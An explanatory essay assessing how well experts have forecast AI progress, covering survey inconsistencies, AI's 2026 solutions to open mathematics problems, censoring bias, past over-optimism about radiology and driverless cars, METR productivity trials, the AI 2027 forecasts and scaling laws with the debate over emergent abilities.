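When AI Impacts asked researchers how long it would be until machines had an even chance of being able to do every task, they answered 20 years, but when it asked for the probability within 20 years, they answered 30%. The 2016 round had the same inconsistency at 40 years. Asking about occupations instead of tasks lowers the 30% to 2%. If machines could do everything within 20 years, that would be 1.7 bits of surprise to someone who had answered 30% and 5.6 bits to someone who had answered 2%.

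A researcher with a settled view of when machines will be able to do all human work should give similar answers to all four versions. The differences suggest that many respondents had no such view and worked out an answer from whatever the wording brought to mind. People asked about occupations had just estimated when machines would replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. These examples may have reminded them of what makes real jobs difficult. But no respondent answered both questions, so the survey can't show that any particular person was inconsistent.

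Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they don't know the cause. They write that if the two questions describe the same event, the difference is an effect of the wording. But the questions differed in other ways too, since only the one about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that respondents may have thought of physical work only when they read "occupations", or may have given the date when employers would adopt the machines despite being told not to. Respondents could hold stable views under either misreading, but then the two dates would answer different questions, and 2116 wouldn't be a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

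Adamczewski prefers to combine the answers to the questions about tasks and occupations. He takes the median instead of the mean, and gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also wants reports to show how much the experts disagree. For 2048, a quarter of them gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave one above 60%. When asked about occupations, one large group put the chance by 2100 near zero and another put it near certainty. He found that other writers had reported the result for tasks far more often than the one for occupations, so most readers have seen only the earlier date. His range is a fairer summary than either date alone, though few respondents may hold the combined view. He has only moderate confidence in combining the questions and very little in preferring the median.

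Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. Extrapolating from those rates gave a median of 19 years, close to the direct forecast for tasks and far from the one for occupations. This mildly supports the earlier date, but respondents were judging only the area they worked in.

Older surveys don't show experts steadily converging on a date. In the survey reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), conducted mostly in 2012 and 2013, respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts obtained about the same date in 2023, though it used a different definition and surveyed different people, and the field had changed almost completely in the intervening decade. Grace advises treating the forecasts as rough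 estimates. They can still be compared between rounds because AI Impacts has kept the wording almost unchanged. The fall from 2060 to 2047 is good evidence that researchers became more optimistic about AI's progress, even if neither year deserves much trust.

### Open problems in mathematics

When respondents in 2023 had to name an occupation that would be among the last for machines to take over, the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers. Science came second with 77, and health care had 56. Researchers evidently considered mathematics one of the hardest things for AI to master, and they gave correspondingly late dates for mathematical milestones.

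The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Human mathematicians had solved only one of them. In the 2023 round, respondents gave an even chance of AI solving a long-standing problem of that rank within 27 years, by around 2050. Todd reports that in December 2024 the median answer from over 1,000 researchers was slightly later, about 2054. AI solved such a problem less than two years after December 2024.

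The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was more optimistic, but its question was easier because it counted AI that "substantially" assisted in a solution. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely. For 2040, a quarter of them gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less.

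Todd's own estimate was 7% by the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". He had expected scores on FrontierMath to rise more slowly and thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems whose answers are known and having new ideas. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, among the few who foresaw such progress. Schmidt predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

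In September 2026, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. On 6 October, OpenAI published results on 372 more open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result took roughly three hours of the computing that OpenAI sells to ordinary subscribers. A computer had checked the complete proof for 42% of the results. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

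Mathematicians were astonished by the solutions, and the blog Proofs and Prompts, in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), invited them to record their gut feelings within days of the announcement. Tim Santens wrote that he had thought of one result, a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis, as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found that the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems relied on a construction that had long been a favourite trick of his. The mathematicians' surprise was partly about mathematics, because they had to judge how hard the problems were as well as what a model could do.

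Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about the pattern of the prime numbers and another of the Millennium Prize problems. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) recounts that a few days later Anthropic released a proof of a problem that computer scientists had treated since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, the still harder question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve.

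*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples, which can refute a general claim with a single case, made up only a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against some people's earlier view that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples.

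Respondents in 2016 gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals within 50 years, so that milestone came about 40 years before its median date. But they also gave it a 10% chance within ten years, which is when it happened. An event given a 10% chance carries 3.3 bits of surprise, no more than the olympiad gold medal did for the AI experts in the 2022 tournament. When forecasters are very unsure of a date, an event can come decades before the median without having been very improbable under their forecast.

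The panel's 10% by 2027 also comes to 3.3 bits, and Todd's 7% to 3.8. These forecasts look worse than those of 2016 because the forecasters had much more to go on, including AI's olympiad gold, which it had already won by late 2025. The forecasts also covered only whether AI would solve a single problem, so they don't measure how far the result went beyond that. By the end of November, AI had solved two Millennium Prize problems and dozens of other famous ones.

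The forecasting error concerns what AI can do rather than its practical effects. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them in all sorts of ways.

### Early arrivals are counted first

Lists of milestones that came sooner than expected can be misleading even if every item on them is correct. Suppose forecasters give 100 milestones a median date ten years away, and half arrive in year 5 and half in year 15. The average error is zero, but a list of the early arrivals would contain 50 milestones that each came five years sooner than forecast.

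Someone who checks in year 6 will find 50 milestones with known dates, all of them five years early, so the forecasters will seem to have badly underestimated progress. The same will be true in year 9, because the 50 late milestones still won't have happened. The average error of the completed milestones won't return to zero until year 15. Statisticians call this problem censoring, which means that some events haven't happened yet, so their forecasts can't be fully scored.

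Censoring is worst for distant dates. If an expert says 2054, an event in 2026 can show that this was much too late, but nothing that happens before 2054 can show that it was too early. Any errors found so far in the long-range answers to the AI Impacts survey must therefore be in the same direction, whatever the respondents' real bias. (The failed predictions of the 1960s, which promised too much, are easy to count now because their dates have passed.)

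A fairer check is to pick a date and include the milestones that AI has *not* reached by then. In the example, a median of ten years implies that half the milestones should have arrived by year 10, and exactly 50 have. Levermore's comparison of ten milestones reached with nine expected works this way, so censoring doesn't distort it. Looking only at the six milestones that came at least three years early would give a false impression. A new count would be much more informative than his, because 28 of the 32 median dates had passed by August 2026.

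Questions with a fixed date avoid the problem only if the scorer waits for that date. A forecaster in the example could have given each of the 100 milestones a 50% chance of arriving by year 10. In year 6, the questions about the 50 milestones that arrived in year 5 are settled as "yes", but the other 50 can't be settled as "no" until year 10. Anyone who scores only the settled questions in year 6 will find that events given a 50% chance happened every time.

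The best evidence on this point comes from contests that scored every question at the deadline. Steinhardt's contest did this for June 2022 and June 2023, and the AI Digest survey did it for the end of 2025. Scoring every question revealed both overestimates and underestimates of progress.

Todd's October 2026 review is more vulnerable to the problem because some of the forecasts it covers were for the end of the year. By October, revenue could already have passed a forecast that was too low, but a forecast that was too high might not yet have looked wrong.

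The mathematical forecasts for 2027 also settled early, so a proper score would have to include the panel's other forecasts for that year. But censoring can't fully explain the results in mathematics, because the list of the 100 most-discussed problems includes the 68 that remain open, and the number solved in six months was far outside the range of the previous three decades.

A current forecast has the same asymmetry. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of the Anthropic staff they surveyed expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. An impressive enough discovery could prove most of the staff right at any time before the deadline, but the doubters can't be proved right until it has passed, and even then people may disagree about what counts as Nobel-level.

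## Cases in which experts expected too much

The dates given in the most famous overestimates of AI passed decades ago.

Herbert Simon, who had helped write the first theorem-proving program, predicted in 1965 that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of "doing any work a man can do". By 1985, the best chess programs played at master level, and the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used a program with thousands of hand-written rules to choose the parts for customers' orders. Each of these programs could do only its one task, and no machine could do all the work of a secretary or a cleaner.

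Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" "within a generation". If a generation is 30 years, his date was 1997. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion that May, but no program could hold a sensible conversation. In November 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting, in three to eight years, a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. By 1978, the end of that range, one of the best programs was Stanford's MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics. In a blind comparison, specialists approved 65% of its choices, a higher share than for any of five Stanford doctors, but it never went into routine use in a hospital.

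People remember these predictions because they failed badly, which makes them a poor guide to what most researchers believed. In a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists that Donald Michie published in 1973, few expected human-level AI within ten years. The rest divided fairly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years, and only the last group can still be right.

Simon and Minsky were wrong about what machines would be able to do. In later cases, the machines often did well in tests, but the experts were wrong about what would happen outside those tests.

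### Radiologists and driverless cars

Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, a period that ended this autumn.

In 2017, Stanford researchers announced a network that found signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays more accurately than the average of four radiologists. But in 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained similar networks and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on these than on X-rays from the hospitals where they were trained. They had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, which helped them predict pneumonia because it was more common at some hospitals than at others.

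Later systems have proved useful in practice. In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, AI reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44%, and doctors found at least as many cancers as without it. But radiologists observed at three Vancouver hospitals spent only about 36% of their time reading images. Even a perfect image reader would have left the rest of their work, which included talking to other doctors, supervising scans and carrying out procedures.

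In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. By 2025, US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology, but demand for radiologists had grown. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training places that year, and the Mayo Clinic employed over 400 radiologists, 55% more than when Hinton made his forecast. He told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair defence of the technical forecast, but a student who followed his advice would have missed a decade of rising demand.

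Predictions about driverless cars were also too optimistic. Chris Urmson, the roboticist who led Google's project, said in a 2015 talk that his eldest son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was determined that he wouldn't need one. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel in commercial service in 2021. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year.

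Self-driving cars had been doing well in tests since 2007, when six finished a course through simulated city traffic on a closed air base. In 2020, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reported that its test drivers in California had needed to take over about once every 30,000 miles. But Americans drive nearly 100 million miles for every death on the road, so a car that does very well in tests can still be far more dangerous than a human driver.

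Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation showed in 2016 how hard it is to establish that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. If a car causes deaths at a rate of r per mile, its chance of driving N miles without causing one is e^(−rN). At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that chance falls to 5% at 275 million miles. A company's cars would have to drive that far without causing a death before the company could be 95% confident that they were safer than people. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 and a half years.

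Waymo opened a service without human drivers in some suburbs of Phoenix in 2020. By early 2026, it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. According to the company's own analysis of 127 million miles, its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. It had about 2,500 cars at the end of 2025, while Musk had expected Tesla to have about a million in 2020. The people who made these forecasts knew the technology well, but they were also promoting their own projects, so the errors may not reflect their private judgment.

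### The developers who thought AI had helped

Hinton and Urmson made their remarks informally, and nobody asked a group of their colleagues for numbers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) collected forecasts before announcing the result of *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a METR study that tested how much AI speeds up experienced programmers.

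Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the developer estimated how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models.

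| Source | Effect of AI on the time needed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The machine learning experts expected a task to take 62% as long with AI as without it, but it took 119% as long, almost twice their forecast. They had received a detailed description of the study and the projects, and Becker and colleagues paid them more for a closer guess. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 102% to 139%.

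The developers were much better at estimating how long a task would take than at estimating how AI would change that time. Their time estimates had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they used AI. They had years of feedback on how long their work took. But a developer who uses AI for a task never finds out how long the same task would have taken without it, which may be why the developers' estimate of AI's effect hardly changed after months of practice.

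Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much of AI, and they already knew their projects so well that it had little to add. The projects were also large, averaging over a million lines of code, and AI lacked people's unwritten knowledge of them. Finally, AI was unreliable, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and correcting its work. These explanations are tentative because the sample was small. AI might have saved time on new or unfamiliar projects.

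The result no longer describes current tools. METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had reduced the time tasks took by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, though both confidence intervals included zero. These figures probably understate the speedup, because the experiment missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. METR believes that developers were getting more benefit from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

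Surveys are easier to run than trials but have their own problems. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. This may be partly because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as building an interactive display of their data. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

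In another study, METR (2026) used transcripts from seven of its technical staff to estimate that a coding agent had cut the time for the tasks they gave it by a factor of between 1.5 and 13, which METR treats as a soft upper bound on the real benefit. A better design gives everyone the same task, as METR did in a pilot study published on 30 November, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). People using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. Since everyone in the pilot had AI, the results don't show how much faster they were than people without it.

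The 19% slowdown is therefore still good evidence about the experts' judgment in 2025 and about how badly people can misjudge AI's help while using it, but not about how much AI helps a programmer at the end of 2026.

### A written test and a laboratory

In biology, experts underestimated how well AI would do on a written test. For a study published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when a model would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. Most expected this only after 2030. The institute then worked with the test's makers to check current models and found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had apparently already done it.

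In mid-2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether AI models could help beginners do laboratory work. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), they randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. For eight weeks, both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. The difference was well within the range of chance.

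The trial could easily have missed a real benefit, because only nine people in it completed the core tasks. The confidence interval for the success rate with AI ran from about a quarter of the rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. There were also signs that AI helped a little. The group with AI had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. An analysis they devised after seeing the data combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range was wide, from 0.74 to 2.62.

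The trial's reported results don't include forecasts from outside experts, so it can't be counted as a case of expert error the way METR's trial can. But Hong and colleagues asked participants what they thought of the models. Over the eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it was helping. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

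The virology test, unlike the trial, measured how well a model answers questions by itself. But Epoch AI refers to a 2025 study, apparently the one about this test, as showing that experts drastically underestimated "uplift", the help that a model gives a person. The forecasters underestimated the model's knowledge, but they could still have expected too much of its help to a beginner. The trial tested only models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show what beginners could do with today's models.

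### The Metaculus tournament

The cases so far are ones that somebody considered worth writing about, so a tournament with a fixed list of questions gives a less selective picture. In 2019, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus, with prize money for the best forecasters. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) calculated the percentile of the forecast at which each result fell. If forecasts have no bias, the results should be spread evenly across the percentiles.

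Taken together, they were. But when Prieto separated the questions by subject, he found errors in opposite directions that had cancelled out:

| Subject | What forecasters did |
|---|---|
| Scores on benchmarks | Expected too little |
| Computing power | Expected too much |
| Number of research papers | Expected too much |
| Economic indicators | Expected slightly too much, possibly by chance |

Prieto doubts that the questions measured whether AI does better in tests than in the world, although the results give that impression. Some of the questions on computing power were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of papers published within six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field. The economic questions came closest to measuring AI's practical effects, and they show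 the weakest bias. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out or very soon afterwards.

The forecasts that were too high tended to be much too high. Results below the median fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been calibrated, four times as many results would have fallen between the 10th and the 50th as below the 10th. The forecasts were only slightly better than treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely, and they were worse than Metaculus's usual forecasts on numerical questions, despite the prize money. A group's forecasts can therefore look unbiased on average and still be a poor guide to any particular part of AI progress.

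### The record of "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 3 April 2025) described month by month how AI might automate AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later, with Kokotajlo's at about 2028.

Other people who followed AI closely also thought progress might be very fast in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for this view. If those arguments had been right, models might have reached a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Time horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 185 days in 2024, so progress had sped up, but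 by less than the arguments implied.

Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged very different results when they first estimated that reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Scores on the programming test SWE-bench Verified were far behind, at 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The time horizon was either on schedule or growing a third too slowly, depending on which of two curves one used, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. AI's contribution to software research was behind partly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had since lowered their estimate of its starting level.

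Forecasters at the AI Futures Project made similar errors in the AI Digest survey. According to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Kokotajlo and his co-author Thomas Larsen did worst relative to other participants on the machine learning test RE-Bench, where they expected faster progress than occurred. They did particularly well on public concern about AI, which rose less than most participants expected.

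By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo had pushed his dates later, with a median of late 2029 for an "automated coder", though the scenario had placed the automation of coding in early 2027. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. He then moved his median earlier, to the middle of 2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* and to November 2027 in its August *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, which gave Lifland's median as January 2030. The August update also raised the estimated pace to 70–90% of the scenario's. Todd repeats that figure and ranks "AI 2027" among the most accurate forecasts he reviewed.

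The largest change came in November, after METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the study to mean that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. That would put the company five months *ahead* of the scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November, so the result carried at least 4.6 bits of surprise. All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

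The surprise depends on an uncertain measurement. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR's estimate of the speed-up from all causes ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR also only tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions. If the true effect of AI was near the bottom of the range, the August forecast was less mistaken than it now seems.

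Lifland and colleagues used several recent trends as well as the model that had just failed. Extending those trends gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. Their original model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. Anyone who dismissed the scenario because its authors had pushed back their dates in 2025 would have needed to reconsider within a year.

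### Do scores come early and practical effects late?

Dwarkesh Patel's rule for cases like these is that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI quotes the rule in its review of the AI Digest survey.

Radiology, driverless cars and METR's trial fit the rule well, and the two biology results are consistent with it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, is also consistent with it. (This Hong is not the one who ran the biology trial.) Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on its combined index of AI capabilities, met the standard it sets for employees.

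There are exceptions to the pattern of benchmark scores coming earlier than forecast and practical effects coming later. Forecasters expected too much on SWE-bench Verified in 2025, and Steinhardt's contestants had expected too much robustness to tampered images. Simon and Minsky are also exceptions, because their machines never had the abilities they predicted. Most people correctly expected little change in employment or economic output by now, so those effects aren't late compared with the forecasts.

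AI revenue grew about twice as much in 2025 as participants in the AI Digest survey expected, even though most of them believed in rapid progress. Because revenue measures what customers pay for AI, this is the clearest counterexample to the idea that AI's practical effects always arrive later than experts expect.

One explanation is that people will pay for AI long before it can do a whole job. A hospital may buy a program that reads only mammograms, and a programmer may subscribe to an assistant whose suggestions need correcting. But a taxi company can't dismiss its drivers until its cars can handle almost everything that happens on the road. Revenue can therefore rise quickly while AI still does few jobs alone.

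Revenue can also grow faster than the work customers get done with AI. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million records of software work at 718 companies that had adopted AI tools at different times. Both coding assistants and more independent AI agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but the companies' software output didn't rise as much. With agents, the delay came from checking new code before the company used it. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back more of the changes. Such a company has good reason to keep paying for AI, but its software output will grow less than its programmers' productivity at writing code.

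Customers may also pay for help they only think they are getting. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, and they could reasonably have renewed their subscriptions. Such mistakes can't explain most of the growth in revenue since then, because the tools have improved and large companies have had time to check what they are buying. But they are a reason not to treat sales as a direct measure of usefulness.

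Revenue forecasts can also be too high. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which collects news relevant to past predictions about AI, lists an October TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. In the same year, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passed the superforecasters' end-of-year forecast by July. A forecaster could therefore have correctly predicted the industry's very fast growth and still have expected too much of OpenAI.

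The evidence better fits a narrower version of the rule, that experts tend to be too early when they predict that AI will take over a whole job. One missing ability, or one slow step that still needs people, can hold up the rest. The November forecast that AI will replace the best human researchers in 2027 is one such prediction. Its supporters can reply that AI research happens mostly on computers and has no patients or pedestrians to protect, so automating it may involve fewer such obstacles than automating radiology or driving did.

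## Why steady technical progress produces surprising results

Experts have expected too little of AI on many benchmarks and too much of it in hospitals and on the roads. But language models' average error in predicting the next fragment of text has fallen so regularly that developers can forecast it from small experiments. Many of the surprises arise because it is hard to tell from this error what a model will be able to do.

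### A predictable error

Scaling laws describe how prediction error falls as developers increase a model's size, its data or its computing power. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When neither data nor computing power held a model back, its error L followed a power law,

L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076

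where N is the number of parameters and N₀ is a constant of about 88 trillion. Multiplying the size by a given factor always shrinks the error by the same proportion. Doubling the size lowers the error by 5%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 16%.

For a model the size of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives an average surprise of about 3.3 bits. For one the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion, it gives 2.3 bits. In terms of probability, the smaller model typically gives the correct next fragment a 10% chance and the larger one gives it 20%. So it takes a model more than a hundred times larger to double that probability. (The 2.3 bits are an extrapolation, and N₀ depends on how a model divides text into fragments, so the proportions are more reliable than the figures themselves.)

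Similar formulas hold for data and computing power. Ten times as much computing power, used in the best way, lowers the error by about 11%. The error can't fall to zero, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of neural networks, therefore gives the error as L = L∞ + A/C^α, where C is size, data or computing power and L∞ is the error that would remain however large C became.

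### Why the average hides particular abilities

Prediction error is an average over everything in the text, including recipes, football reports and sums. Suppose one fragment in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model's error on these answers falls from five bits to zero. The model has learned arithmetic, but its average error has fallen by only 0.00005 bits, too little to notice on a graph.

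*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) makes this point by comparing a model's abilities to the weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than a particular day. Besides GPT-3's arithmetic, it cites DeepMind's Gopher. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, every version of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. Google's program-writing models barely improved as they grew a hundredfold. Then one more doubling, from 68 to 138 billion parameters, raised the share of their programs that solved a given problem from 6% to 13%.

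A scaling law can therefore justify spending money on a larger model without telling the buyer what it will be good at.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By definition, nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models' scores.

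One example is a test called Word in Context, in which a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when its prompt contained one solved example. Its developers suspected that the cause was its design, which processes text in one direction only, and suggested training a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. But Google's PaLM did better than chance with the same one-directional design and three times as many parameters.

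Techniques can be emergent too. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to reason in steps helped with mathematical word problems only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Anyone who tried it on a small model, as the MATH paper did with GPT-2, would have had good reason to drop it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come from how the tasks are scored. Suppose a task has n steps and a single mistake ruins the answer. If the model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability pⁿ.

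| Accuracy on each step | All 10 steps right | All 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |

Accuracy on each step rises gradually down the table, while success on the whole task rises sharply. By the same reasoning, if every answer in GPT-3's three-digit addition problems had four digits, the increase from 8% to 80% of problems correct between its two largest versions would correspond to a rise from 53% to 95% accuracy on each digit.

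Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how tests are scored, using multiplication and four-digit addition on GPT-3 and related models. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test problems and found that the small models' scores were above zero. A test with 100 questions can't distinguish a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts from one that never does. In a large collection of tests that used 39 scoring methods, two all-or-nothing methods, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

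This explains many jumps well, but the jumps still matter because people who use AI usually care about the whole task. A company can't pay its staff from a payroll in which nine out of ten digits are correct. The formula also helps forecasters only if they know p and n. Suppose a forecaster expects 95% accuracy on each step when the truth is 99%. They are off by four percentage points, but on a task of 100 steps they will expect almost certain failure from a system that succeeds more than a third of the time.

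Scoring does not explain every case either. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues examined models at many points during training. Performance on MMLU and a similar Chinese test began to improve only after prediction error had fallen below a certain level. This was still true when they scored the probability the model gave to the correct option instead of marking answers right or wrong. In the addition experiments of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that differed only in their random starting conditions fell into two groups, even under a continuous score. This makes frontier systems harder to forecast, because a company can rarely afford to train its largest model several times to see which group it falls into.

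*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps but not all. A forecaster who has to predict an all-or-nothing score faces much the same difficulty whether or not the choice of score explains the jump.

### Attempts to predict task scores

Researchers have since tried to forecast the scores themselves. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores jumped, fell as models improved, rose and then fell, or showed no clear trend. Small changes in the set-up could also change the trend. On one test of common sense, scores followed a clean trend in one team's experiments but rose and fell in another's.

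The results were better for Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and fitted the formula

−ln Q = A/C^α

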